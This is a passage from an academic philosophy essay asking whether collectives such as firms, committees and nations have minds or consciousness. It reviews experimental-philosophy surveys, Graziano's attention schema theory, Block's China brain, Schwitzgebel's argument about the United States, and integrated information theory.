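In the best-known of these experiments, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described either a human or a simple robot that had to find a red box among boxes of other colours and move it. In another version, the box gave the human or robot an electric shock, and it didn't try to move the box again. Philosophers said that the robot neither saw red nor felt pain, as we would expect if they were judging whether it had experiences. Non-philosophers also denied that it felt pain, but said that it saw red. Several later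 studies found the same result. If non-philosophers were sorting mental states by whether there is something it is like to have them, they should have given the same answer about seeing red and feeling pain.

This objection is weaker than it looks, partly because Wyrwa's own earlier paper, *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (2022), argues that these experiments leave the question open. Seeing red and feeling pain are only two of the many states that philosophers call phenomenal. A proper test would cover the rest, including hearing, smelling and imagining, as well as mental states that aren't phenomenal. Nobody has established which everyday words would make people think about the experience itself.

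Wyrwa objects more convincingly that supporters of the phenomenal stance often treat experiences and emotions as the same thing, although many experiences are not emotional. If we learned that a creature could see purple and do nothing else, we would hardly worry about its welfare. Wyrwa therefore proposes an "affective stance", in which our concern depends on the emotions and moods we attribute. Wyrwa also reports experiments in which attributing certain conscious states to someone made people less inclined to think that person could be wronged, the opposite of what the phenomenal stance predicts.

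Robbins and Jack could reply that they had pleasant and unpleasant experiences in mind all along. That would leave a small disagreement about whether people would still care about a creature's distress if they thought the creature didn't feel it.

Agency can also matter morally. Theriault and Young describe a later study by Sytsma and Machery that asked people whether lethal experiments would be acceptable. People's answers about monkeys depended on whether monkeys could have experiences, but their answers about a newly discovered alien species depended on the aliens' agency, and the aliens' capacity for experience made no difference. With a single alien, agency mattered and experience had a small effect. A species is many individuals and not a group agent, so the study doesn't quite show how people would judge harm to a collective. But perhaps they would object to destroying a nation because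 it governs itself and makes plans, without thinking that it could suffer.

### Awareness as a model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that attributing awareness is essential to prediction. *Attributing Awareness to Others* (Graziano, 2019) sets out his attention schema theory. A brain can't process everything at once, so it has to concentrate on some signals at the expense of others. Graziano argues that the brain keeps track of this by building a simplified model of attention, which he calls an attention schema. When we think "she is aware of it", we are applying such a model to someone else.

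He asks us to imagine a machine that has to predict, moment by moment, what a man will do in a small room. There is a doughnut on a table, a puddle in front of the table and a phone on a shelf in the corner. Graziano gives the machine everything that the intentional stance could provide, including the man's beliefs, desires and goals, and rolls it all into a probability for each thing he might do. The machine still doesn't know what the man is attending to, so it estimates this from such clues as where he is looking and how bright or noisy each object is. It then calculates

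P(action) = C × P(prior)

where P(prior) is the probability based on his beliefs and desires, and C is how much of his attention the object has, from 0 to 1.

Suppose he has a 30 percent chance of eating the doughnut if he gives it his full attention. While he looks around and C is 0.1, the machine predicts a 3 percent chance that he will eat it. When he stares at the doughnut and C rises to 0.9, the predicted chance rises to 27 percent. But his attention is limited, so the more he attends to the doughnut, the more likely he is to walk into the puddle. If the phone rings, C for the phone rises sharply and he becomes less likely to reach for the doughnut, even though he is still just as hungry.

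This exposes a gap in Dennett's procedure for attributing beliefs. The puddle is in plain view and the man would rather keep his shoes dry, so under Dennett's rule of thumb, we should assume he knows about it and predict that he will step over it. An observer who sees that he is absorbed in the doughnut will predict his behavior better. The same is true of collectives. If the river committee spends three meetings arguing over who should be chairman, it may leave the gate shut even though its papers include a high reading. An observer who has seen the agenda can allow for this without giving up the agent model.

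However, the committee could be attentive or distracted in this sense without feeling anything. The observer benefits from estimating which information is guiding the committee's decisions, and this guiding role is close to what Block calls access consciousness. Graziano says his theory is meant to explain why people claim to have experiences, not how the brain produces experience. On his account, the brain's model of attention leaves out the neurons, so it represents attention as something invisible and weightless that reaches out from a person and takes hold of things, and people describe this as consciousness. "She is aware of it" is then useful to think because it roughly describes her attention, which is physical. Someone who believes that experience is more than attention could accept all of the machine's predictions and still deny that experience had contributed to any of them.

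*Implicit Model of Other People's Visual Attention as an Invisible, Force-Carrying Beam* (Guterstam, Kean and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which Graziano and his colleagues looked for signs that people model attention this way. Participants saw a picture of a paper tube standing on a table, with a face looking at it from one side, and judged how far the tube could tilt before it fell. They judged that it could tilt about half a degree further towards the face than away from it, as if something coming from the eyes were pushing on it. The effect disappeared when the face was blindfolded or turned away, and when the researchers told participants that it was looking past the tube at the wall behind. Only about 5 percent of the participants said afterwards that vision involves something coming out of the eyes.

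The last of these controls is important because the face pointed the same way as before and only the participants' belief about what it was looking at had changed. But the experiment doesn't test Graziano's main claim, because participants had to predict what a tube would do rather than what a person would do. The imaginary beam also made their judgements slightly worse.

Many people use facial expression, not just gaze, to judge what someone is aware of. This is evidence against the objection that people don't need a model of attention if they can just follow someone's gaze. In Bio and Graziano's *Using Smiles, Frowns, and Gaze to Attribute Conscious States to Others*, 588 people judged how aware a cartoon face was of an object beside it, such as a birthday cake or a bloody knife. The eyes pointed either towards the object or away from it, and the expression either suited the object or didn't.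 Of the 588, 100 relied mostly on gaze, 115 mostly on expression and 91 on both. People who combined the two cues successfully also tended to do better on separate tests of social understanding.

This is evidence against the idea that people only follow gaze, but the other 282 participants, about 48 percent, used neither cue consistently. They also scored comparatively low on the tests of social understanding. They may have been bad at judging other people's minds, or they may have been answering the online survey carelessly. Again, none of the participants were predicting anyone's behaviour.

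Work on artificial neural networks comes closer to testing usefulness. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that an attention schema improved performance specifically on judging, categorising or predicting the attention of other agents. This supports Graziano's view that a model of attention is useful, but the result gives no reason to think that the networks, or the agents they judged, experienced anything.

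Trying to predict something can also make people see more of a mind in it. Adam Waytz and colleagues showed people videos in which a robot began a task, such as clearing dishes from a table, and then paused. Some participants earned a bonus for predicting what it would do next, while others only watched. Theriault and Young report that those who were paid to predict rated the robot higher on a set of questions about its consciousness, emotions and intentions. This seems to conflict with the idea that we attribute goals to things in order to predict them and attribute experience to them in order to care about them. But even if trying to predict the robot made people attribute feelings to it, attributing those feelings may not have helped them predict it.

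### What people will say about a firm

In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested whether people treat beliefs and feelings differently when attributing them to a group. Participants rated sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed states such as believing, intending and wanting, and five attributed states such as joy, pain and vividly imagining a purple square. Sytsma and Machery later gave the same ten sentences to 51 students, as they report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. They gave another 22 students a list of things that Acme might do. Some were normal for a firm, such as suing a competitor, and others were possible only for an individual, such as eating a burrito.

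| Kind of sentence about Acme | Knobe and Prinz: range of average ratings | Sytsma and Machery: range of average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, intentions, wants, decisions | 5.2 to 6.6 | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| Feelings and other experiences | 2.1 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| Things firms do | not tested | 6.2 to 6.7 |
| Things only individuals do | not tested | 1.2 to 2.0 |

Both groups of participants were much more willing to say that Acme had beliefs than that it had feelings. Similarly, *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, Knobe's article in Scientific American, reports that people were willing to say that God could think, remember and plan but not that God could feel pleasure, pain or fear. They answered the same way about Google.

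Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and withhold it from groups because of what groups are made of. Sytsma and Machery object that groups also behave differently from individuals. A firm can't smile, laugh or cry, so "Acme is experiencing great joy" may sound odd only because Acme can't do what joyful people do. Participants could give that sentence a low rating without ever having thought about experience as such. This fits the example of the dog, because if "pain" is useful mostly for predicting limping and bad temper, people have a good reason not to apply it to something that can show neither.

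Knobe and Prinz had tried to answer this objection in advance by describing how Microsoft might become depressed. When its cash ran low, one department would warn the others, which would stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. This state, they argued, would have much the same causes and effects as depression in a person. Sytsma and Machery reply that participants who read about Acme probably don't imagine anything like this, and that people may recognise depression by bodily signs such as insomnia. Their student participants gave "Acme Corporation has insomnia" an average rating of only 2.0.

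They then told 48 people about a stockbroker who defines depression in Microsoft's way and says Acme is in such a state. "Acme Corporation is depressed" received an average rating of 4.1, and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" received 4.0. The word "feeling" made no detectable difference, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest one. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, which suggests that describing what depression does made attributing it to a firm more acceptable, but not fully natural.

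Knobe and Prinz also described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people answered 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A body unlike ours therefore doesn't stop people from attributing feelings. Knobe and Prinz suspect that people are reluctant to attribute feelings to Acme because it is made up of other agents. But the chair also differs from Acme in behaving like an individual, so the comparison doesn't support their explanation over Sytsma and Machery's.

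### One word and one missing phrase

In another experiment, Knobe and Prinz compared sentences with and without the word "feeling". Both sentences were about the same firm, which seemed to avoid the objection about behaviour. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" sounded much more natural than "Acme Corp. is feeling regret". But only the sentence without "feeling" mentioned what the regret was about. Sytsma and Machery reversed this, so that only the sentence with "feeling" mentioned what the regret was about.

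| Acme... | Knobe and Prinz (extra phrase only without "feeling") | Sytsma and Machery (extra phrase only with "feeling") |
|---|---|---|
| regrets | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| is feeling regret | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| is upset | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| is feeling upset | 1.9 | 3.9 |

The preference for sentences without "feeling" disappeared. In the second column, the sentences with "feeling" scored slightly higher, though neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level. The extra phrase clearly matters, but the table doesn't rule out an effect of "feeling". Among sentences with the extra phrase, "feeling" lowers the rating from 6.1 to 3.9 for regret and from 5.3 to 3.9 for being upset. Among sentences without it, the rating also falls, by smaller amounts, though "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a complete sentence. These comparisons are only suggestive because they are between different groups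 of participants.

Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, asked about 60 people to rate how natural sentences sounded. He varied whether the sentence was about a group or an individual, whether it used a word such as "feeling", and whether it gave any context. Some participants rated "McDonalds is feeling upset" and "McDonalds is upset about the court's recent ruling", while others rated the same sentences about someone called Donald. Context made the sentences about groups sound significantly more natural but made no difference to those about individuals. Wording such as "feeling" had no significant effect, with or without context.

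Wyrwa says that better-balanced studies failed to replicate Knobe and Prinz's difference. This is true of the effect of the word "feeling", but not of the larger difference between "Acme believes" and "Acme is in pain", which Sytsma and Machery found again. Arico's study doesn't count against that larger difference either. His sentences without "feeling" included "The battalion is in excruciating pain" and "Cisco Systems is exhausted", which already attribute experiences on any ordinary reading. He showed that adding "feeling" to such sentences changes little, but he didn't show that people accept statements about a firm's pain as readily as statements about its plans.

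It is also unclear what people mean when they accept such a sentence. "The Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl" may be a comment on the players. Arico says his results don't rule out that the context leads people to use "proud" in a looser sense. "The sun is trying to come out" also sounds natural, though nobody thinks the sun is trying. Ratings of this kind are evidence about how people attribute minds and when they find it useful or fitting to do so, but they can't establish which collectives have minds.

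Bryce Huebner and colleagues put similar questions to students in Hong Kong and the United States, and the Hong Kong students were more willing to attribute experiences to groups. Theriault and Young connect this with a greater emphasis on collective identity in Eastern cultures. The Hong Kong students were taking courses in English and answered in English, so the gap might have been different in Cantonese. Whatever explains the gap, how likely a bank is to feel pain doesn't depend on which students are surveyed.

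## Whether a collective could be conscious

Whether a firm has feelings depends on what makes anything conscious, and philosophers often test theories of consciousness on imaginary collectives. The best-known example, which Ned Block described in 1978, is a nation whose people imitate a single brain.

### A nation that copies a brain

Block argued against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects. Pain, for example, is whatever state normally results from bodily damage and leads to wincing, complaining and avoiding the cause. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the state is realized in neurons or in something else. One version of functionalism describes a mind with a machine table, which lists, for each combination of state and input, what the system will do and which state it will enter next.

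In *The China Brain*, Block imagines that the government of China converts to functionalism and agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion people gets a two-way radio that connects them to other people and to an artificial body. Satellites display letters, visible from anywhere in the country, that show which state the system is in. If someone pricks the artificial body's finger, signals go out, the right people respond, and the hand pulls away. The people carry out the same machine table as a human mind, so a functionalist seems to have to say that the nation is in pain, even if every citizen is comfortable.

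Block finds this absurd. *Functionalism and qualia* explains that he accuses functionalism of "liberalism", meaning that it grants minds to things that have none. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, describes the argument's conclusion more narrowly, as the claim that functionalism can't account for how states like pain feel. Someone could accept that claim and still think the nation has beliefs and goals.

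The argument relies on our intuition that the nation would feel nothing. According to Sayan, Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that representing the full complexity of a mind would take at least 10^30,000,000 people, too many for anyone to imagine well enough to have reliable intuitions about them. That is roughly the number of on-off patterns that a hundred million light-sensitive cells can form. Their reply is weaker if the people copy neurons instead of the entries in a table, because the brain has about 10^11 neurons, so each of a billion people would have to stand in for only about a hundred. List quotes a better reply from Bryce Huebner, who says it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bones could be conscious. Since we know that such a mass can be conscious, failing to imagine a conscious nation is weak evidence against one.

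### Rabbits, squids and mammoths

*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) considers a real nation instead of the imaginary one. Materialism is the view that we are conscious because the matter we are made of is organised in the right way. The argument is as follows.

1. Rabbits are conscious, because their brains and bodies are much like ours.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would also be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
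3. Some of these aliens could have bodies in separate pieces, or parts with minds of their own, so neither feature rules out consciousness.
4. If rabbits are conscious, an alien of this kind could be conscious without being any cleverer than a rabbit.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually cite to explain why brains are conscious, and has them at least as fully as a rabbit does.
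6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel uses "the United States" to mean a physical thing that has people as some or all of its parts. He concludes that it has its own stream of experience, in addition to its citizens' experiences.

He supports the third premise with two invented species. One of them, the supersquid, is as intelligent as we are and writes about its dreams and emotions. Its brain is spread over a thousand tentacles, which exchange signals by light. It can detach the tentacles and send them off to hunt while they keep exchanging signals, and its thinking hardly changes. If a supersquid was conscious with its tentacles attached, it would be odd to say that it stopped being conscious when it detached them.

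The other species, the antheads, look like woolly mammoths and behave much like people, though they think about ten times more slowly. They settle on Earth, go to school, hold political office and enjoy Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons, and none of the insects understands Shakespeare.

Schwitzgebel then connects the two species by imagining a squid no smarter than a rabbit, whose central body shrinks over many generations until it does little but reproduce. Its limbs learn to feed themselves, and they shelter in a moving hive that looks like a mammoth. The animal has become a colony, but it is hard to say in which generation the individual became a group.

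The fifth premise is about the real world. The brain's 10^11 neurons have about a thousand connections each, which makes 10^14 connections. The United States has only about 3 × 10^8 people, but a human eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells, and most of what Americans see is the work of other people. If we count one three-hundredth of this stimulation as information passing between people, we get 3 × 10^8 × 10^8 ÷ 300, which is also 10^14. The fraction is a guess, and a cell responding to a road sign functions differently from a connection between neurons. Schwitzgebel doesn't need the totals to match, since a mouse can be conscious with fewer than 10^8 neurons. He also grants that transferring a lot of information isn't enough for consciousness, since an enormous computer download presumably isn't conscious.

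He therefore points to what the country does with its information. Its army goes around mountains. It watches for asteroids, counts its people in a census, and tells other countries its position on foreign affairs. He thinks this takes at least as much coordination and intelligence as a hamster has.

None of this requires group agency to be irreducible. Moen may be right that we can explain everything a country does in terms of its members. But we may also be able to explain everything a rabbit does in terms of its neurons, and few people would conclude that the rabbit feels nothing.

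The fifth premise is the weakest because it relies only on a broad description of what materialists think matters, such as complex information processing and self-monitoring. A country could monitor itself by taking a census, for example, without having the kind of self-monitoring that makes a rabbit conscious. Schwitzgebel applied four detailed theories of consciousness to the country in his argument, but found the results too complicated to include.

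### Objections and ways out

Andy Clark has argued that consciousness depends on neurons exchanging large amounts of information in very close synchrony, which people can't match by talking and writing to one another. Schwitzgebel replies that consciousness may require this in animals on Earth, but that we would have no good reason to deny consciousness to a planet-sized alien just because signals took hours to cross its brain.

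Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations depend on what its citizens intend. A column of mercury doesn't become conscious when we use it as a thermometer. But people who use a thermometer are outside it, while citizens are parts of their country, as the insects are parts of an anthead.

David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might lack consciousness because its abilities come mainly from those of individual people and only slightly from the relations between them. If two tiny people sat in a mammoth's hump and controlled it by talking to each other, they might be the only ones having experiences. Schwitzgebel answers that the 300 million people in the United States exchange a great deal of information, unlike the two in the mammoth. He adds that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come mostly from one specialised part of its brain,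 which then passes the result to the rest.

Dennett objected on practical grounds that calling the United States conscious was more misleading than plainly false, because it would encourage people to expect the country to work like a human being. Schwitzgebel replies that we can call the country conscious without expecting this. When it is angry it may impose an embargo, but no blood rushes to its head, and we needn't claim to know what imposing an embargo feels like. This protects the claim from false predictions, but leaves it with hardly any predictions at all. An observer can predict the embargo from the country's beliefs and goals, without assuming that it is conscious.

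Schwitzgebel also describes three ways for a materialist to reject the conclusion by denying his assumptions about people, rabbits or aliens. The first is to deny that anyone is conscious, which seems at least as strange as a conscious country. The second is to say that consciousness is very rare, perhaps because it requires language. That excludes dogs and human infants, and might not exclude the United States, which threatens and negotiates in words. The third is to require neurons arranged as they are in a brain. Block and John Searle lean toward this view, but both allow that something sufficiently like human biology might be enough, and neither specifies which similarities matter. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has shown that the country is conscious or only challenged materialists to find a theory that explains why it isn't.

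### Conscious wholes with conscious parts

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that can each feel pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain. Schwitzgebel calls such rules anti-nesting principles and repeats a counterexample from Block. Suppose tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and each takes over the work of a neuron, or part of one. You would talk and act exactly as before, but under Putnam's rule you would no longer feel anything.

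Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a narrower rule. Suppose a whole is organised in a way that would normally give it some conscious state. It still lacks that state if two conditions hold:

- Some part of the whole has a job that it can do only by having conscious thoughts about the whole.
- If no part did a job of that kind, the whole would no longer have the organisation that would normally make it conscious.

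An anthead can be conscious because the insects inside it have no thoughts about the mammoth they are part of. You can be conscious even if the creatures in your brain know all about you, because ordinary neurons could do their work. Americans, however, vote, enlist and make policy partly because of what they think the United States is and should do. Without such thoughts, the country wouldn't act in the complex ways that made it seem conscious.

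Oddly, the principle would rule out consciousness in the groups that best meet List and Pettit's criteria for agency, even if they otherwise qualified. A committee, for example, keeps its views consistent because its members think about what it has already decided, and those thoughts would disqualify it. But the principle wouldn't exclude an ant colony, as long as no ant has thoughts about the colony.

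The first of three problems that Schwitzgebel (2016) raises in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* is that the principle leaves room for other conscious groups of people. He cares more about whether any such groups exist than about whether the United States is one. Kammerer accepts that we might already belong to a conscious group without knowing it.

Another problem is that the group's experience could depend on a member's mood. Leo, who belongs to a conscious group, manages its video feed from part of an ocean trench. On Monday he doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out, but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and about to stop, until he reflects that the group would lose sight of the trench. Thinking about the group now keeps him working, so Kammerer's principle seems to imply that the group stops seeing the trench, although the feed hasn't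 changed. When Leo cheers up on Thursday, the group would see it again. Kammerer could reply that the job doesn't require Leo to think about the group, since he managed without doing so on Monday. But if we can break any job into steps simple enough to need no conscious thought, then no job requires thinking about the group, and the principle excludes nothing.

Schwitzgebel's last objection is that the principle is ad hoc. Kammerer defends it by arguing that we should prefer simpler explanations, and so should attribute consciousness to something only when we can't explain its behaviour by the mental states of others. If this is a general rule, it also counts against attributing consciousness to humans, since cells or molecules could in principle explain what people do. If it applies only to minds within minds, it seems to have been chosen to exclude the United States. A group-level explanation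 can also be the simpler one. For example, we might say that an army landed at a certain beach because the beach offered the clearest route to the capital. Explaining the landing by the motives of every general and private would take far longer.

Kammerer could use Moen's answer that neurons aren't strategic agents to make the restriction less arbitrary. But simplicity still seems a poor guide to experience. The shortest description of the river committee changed at its 199th decision, and it is hard to believe that a committee could lose its feelings because its record had grown longer.

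### Integrated information

List thinks whether a group has experiences depends on a "bridge principle", a rule that links how a system works to what, if anything, it feels. He bases his case against group consciousness on neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. On this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another as a whole, and a quantity called Φ (phi) measures this dependence.

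In an invented example, four people sit in a circle, each holding a card that reads yes or no. They all change their cards at once by a fixed rule. If the rule is that each person reverses their own card, we can divide the circle into two pairs and predict each pair's next cards without looking at the other pair, so Φ is zero.

Now suppose each person copies the card of the neighbour on the left. If we divide the circle into two pairs of neighbours, one person in each pair is copying someone in the other pair. Knowing only one pair's cards, and treating the other pair's as coin tosses, we can't predict one of the next cards, which is an uncertainty of one bit. The other pair adds another bit, so Φ is 2. We use this division because, after an adjustment for the size of the parts, it leaves the least uncertainty. Finally, suppose the two people in each pair copy each other. Everyone now depends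 on somebody else, but dividing the circle between the pairs leaves no uncertainty, and Φ is zero again. (Tononi's later versions define Φ somewhat differently.)

The theory may explain why damage to different parts of the brain has different effects on consciousness. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems not to produce experience, and the theory's supporters argue that this is because it is much less integrated. Researchers have also recorded how people's brains respond to magnetic pulses. In people who are awake, the response is varied and spreads widely across the cortex. When consciousness fades, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

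List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in groups. First, large organisations divide into largely self-contained departments, like the pairs that copied each other. Second, if we replaced part of a board of directors with a random process, the rest would keep working in a fairly orderly way, so its members depend on one another less closely than parts of a cortex do. Third, most of a group's information processing happens inside its members' heads. He concludes that a typical group agent has a Φ above zero but far below a mouse's. He can't calculate it, because that would require a complete wiring diagram and probably an impractical amount of computing.

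List's argument needs only one part of the theory, the claim that consciousness requires a high Φ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that does mechanical arithmetic and has a very high Φ but shows no sign of intelligence. This suggests that a high Φ isn't enough for consciousness, but it may still be necessary.

A separate argument rests on Tononi's exclusion postulate, under which only the system with the highest Φ is conscious when one integrated system lies inside another. The whole brain has some integration, but the cortex has more, so the experience belongs to the cortex alone. In a committee, Φ is presumably highest inside each member's head, so the members are conscious and the committee isn't, even if its own Φ is substantial. Tononi defends the postulate by appealing to simplicity and, with Christof Koch, by arguing that every experience has definite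 contents.

Schwitzgebel objects that a large and complicated enough election could, in theory, integrate more information than a voter's brain. Under the exclusion postulate, every voter would then lose consciousness while continuing to talk and behave as usual, and one more ballot might be enough to cause the change. He also finds it strange that Tononi grants a tiny amount of consciousness to a light sensor but resists granting any to a group.

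The theory's standing remains uncertain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) tested the two theories in 256 people, using predictions that supporters of both had helped to set in advance. The study didn't find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and global neuronal workspace theory also failed important tests. The study didn't measure Φ, so it neither confirms nor refutes the part of integrated information theory that List relies on.

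### Platoons and tennis partners

Max Kramer replies to List in *What it might be like to be a group agent*. Kramer accepts that many organisations divide easily into departments, but thinks that some groups don't. In a battle, soldiers in a platoon constantly exchange information about their supplies and the enemy. In doubles tennis, replacing one player with a random process would change everything done by the other, who would have to cover the whole court alone. Long-term couples rely on each other to remember things, so some of what they know depends on the connection between them.

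The tennis example is a good answer to List's claim about boards, since it shows that members of some groups depend closely on one another. It is weaker evidence that the pair has a high Φ, because Kramer counts only information relevant to the group's task, whereas Φ depends on everything the physical parts do. Each player's brain does a great deal of processing between glances at her partner, and dividing the pair into individual players leaves almost all of that processing intact.

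Kramer also rejects the exclusion postulate. A group could have a definite experience that differs from each of its members', just as several people can each have a definite experience of the same scene. To make a separate group perspective plausible, Kramer suggests that a group could be aware of the most common age among its members even though each knows only their own age. But unless somebody collects the ages, the group can't use the most common age in reasoning or action, so it doesn't have access to that information.

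Without the exclusion postulate, Kramer faces the combination problem, which is to explain how the experiences of many subjects could combine into the experience of one. The philosopher Sam Coleman imagines one person who sees only red and another who sees only blue. If a larger subject saw both, it would have neither of the original points of view, since each included one colour and nothing else. Drawing on Roelofs, Kramer answers that an experience can seem to exclude everything else when it is isolated but lose that character when it is part of a larger whole. This answer makes combination conceivable but doesn't establish when combination happens.

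If a group is ever conscious, Kramer expects its experience to come and go with its tasks. A company might be conscious only during working hours. A platoon might see and hear, because its soldiers share what they see and hear, but have no sense of touch. If one soldier heard a loud noise and another heard silence, the platoon would probably hear the noise, because its task depends on noticing noises. These guesses follow from the assumption that groups integrate whatever their tasks need, and nobody has found a way to check the guesses.

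### A milder kind of group consciousness

Pettit once argued that groups with minds of their own don't need collective consciousness. In his 2018 article "Consciousness Incorporated" he accepts group consciousness of some kind, but hopes to avoid anything very mysterious. Schwitzgebel tries to work out what kind Pettit accepts in a blog post, *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019).

On the weakest reading, "the audience was alarmed" means only that enough people in the audience felt alarm. On the strongest, an audience of 300 has 301 streams of experience, one for each person and one for the audience itself. Pettit takes a position in between. He compares a group to a statue, which is nothing but molecules arranged in a suitable way. His example, like that of the employees and their pay rise, is a group that endorses P, Q and R together although no member believes all three.

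*Flavors of Group Consciousness* asks what makes this a conscious belief of the group. If the belief is conscious because individuals consciously endorse its separate parts and a rule combines them, then only individuals have experiences, and Pettit has given a more complicated way of deciding which experiences count as the group's. If the group itself has the experience of thinking "P, Q and R, that's right", when no member does, the view is much closer to the radical one. Pettit may intend neither answer. He prefers the word "coawareness", which he seems to equate with access consciousness, and says he is setting aside phenomenal consciousness.

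Roelofs, in a comment on the post, defends a position between these two, in which a group has a real experience of its own, made entirely of its members' experiences. No member would notice it, because each has only a piece of it, and the group wouldn't notice the pieces. That would explain why nobody has ever reported being part of a larger experience, but it also means the lack of such reports can't count against the view.

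### One committee, several theories

Even if the river committee passes every reasonable test for agency, whether it has experiences depends on which bridge principle is true. List considers several and finds a difficulty with each.

| What experience goes with | Whether the committee has it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Yes | Simple robots and perhaps thermostats would have it too |
| Thoughts about one's own mental states | Yes, if it keeps track of its own views | Most animals probably have no such thoughts |
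| A living brain with the right activity | No | It is unclear what matters about brains |
| A "global workspace" that collects information and shares it throughout the system | Yes, if its meetings do this | This may explain only access to information |
| Integrated information | Very little, or none under the exclusion postulate | The theory is controversial |

Learning more about the committee wouldn't resolve most of this disagreement. We could test what the committee wants by replacing its members or rerouting the river, but someone who thinks experience requires a brain and someone who thinks it requires a workspace could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the committee is conscious.

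Researchers can test theories of consciousness on people because people can report what they saw, and nobody seriously doubts that people are conscious. A committee can also report that it is worried, but the report might not describe an experience of the committee's own, and we can't compare it with a committee known to be conscious, because we have none.

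## Whether usefulness can replace a definition of consciousness

Since we have no test for whether a committee is conscious, we could instead ask whether it is useful to model it as conscious, which we can at least investigate. This would apply a usefulness criterion, the rule that a system has a mental property if modelling it as having that property gives better predictions than the available alternatives.

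1. We attribute minds to one another because doing so predicts behaviour well.
2. We have no other evidence about anyone else's mind.
3. If no evidence could reveal a difference, we can drop it.
4. So we can drop the difference between "conscious" and "usefully modelled as conscious", and use the second phrase in place of the first.

If the argument works, we only need to find out which model of the river committee predicts best, and we don't have to decide between the theories of consciousness that disagree about the committee.

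### Turing's convention and Dennett's notebook

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same is true of a person. He noted that instead of arguing about this endlessly, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

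Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody would like the comparison. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that most people who shared Jefferson's view would give it up rather than doubt that anyone else had a mind.

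This supports the first two premises, but Turing didn't draw the conclusion. He wanted to replace the word "think", and said there was still a mystery about consciousness, which we needn't solve to answer his question.

The idea of dropping undetectable differences comes more from Dennett. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) defends a method he calls heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of someone else. A researcher records what people say about their experience, interprets it as expressing their beliefs, and treats those beliefs as data without assuming that they are true.

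His serious example is an experiment by the psychologist Roger Shepard, in which people had to say whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Most said they rotated one of the objects in their minds. Shepard tested this by timing their answers, and found that the time rose steadily with the angle, as if they were rotating an image at about 60 degrees per second. Other psychologists then proposed different explanations of the timing.

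The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that a theory of consciousness has to explain experiences themselves, not just what people believe about them. Dennett replied that if you had an experience you didn't believe you had, it would be as hidden from you as from everyone else. He added that if you believed you had an experience that you didn't have, researchers would need to explain the belief. So he thinks researchers lose no usable data by studying only beliefs.

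But Dennett calls this method only the beginning of a science of consciousness. It lists what a theory must explain and leaves the choice of theory open. Chalmers and the psychologist Max Velmans would go further and trust people's reports unless there is a reason to doubt them. *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (2010) also recommends giving up Dennett's neutrality about whether reports are true. When Dennett challenged his critics to name an experiment that their approach allows and his doesn't, Chalmers conceded that both allow the same experiments but said they lead to different interpretations of the results.

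We could use Dennett's method on a committee. Suppose the river committee's chairman announces after a flood that the committee is in anguish. We would record the announcement and look for its causes. We might find that several members were distressed and one of them drafted the statement. This would explain the announcement without supposing that the committee felt anything. It wouldn't prove that the committee felt nothing, any more than explaining a rabbit's behavior by its neurons would prove that the rabbit has no feelings.

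### What predictive success supports

Good predictions are better evidence for beliefs and goals than for experience. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single underlying set of beliefs can predict a language model's different outputs, and finds that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction. It adds that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that attributing phenomenal consciousness to language models requires more caution than attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires.

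The word "better" in the criterion is also a problem, because the result depends on which alternatives are allowed. For the dog with a thorn in its paw, a list of everything pain does predicts just as well as saying that the dog feels pain. If the list is allowed, a strict reading of the criterion implies that neither the dog nor any person is conscious. A defender could exclude the list, or say that it attributes pain in other words, but then the robot dog would also count as conscious. Functionalists may welcome this result, but people who reject functionalism have no reason to accept it, because it depends on that theory.

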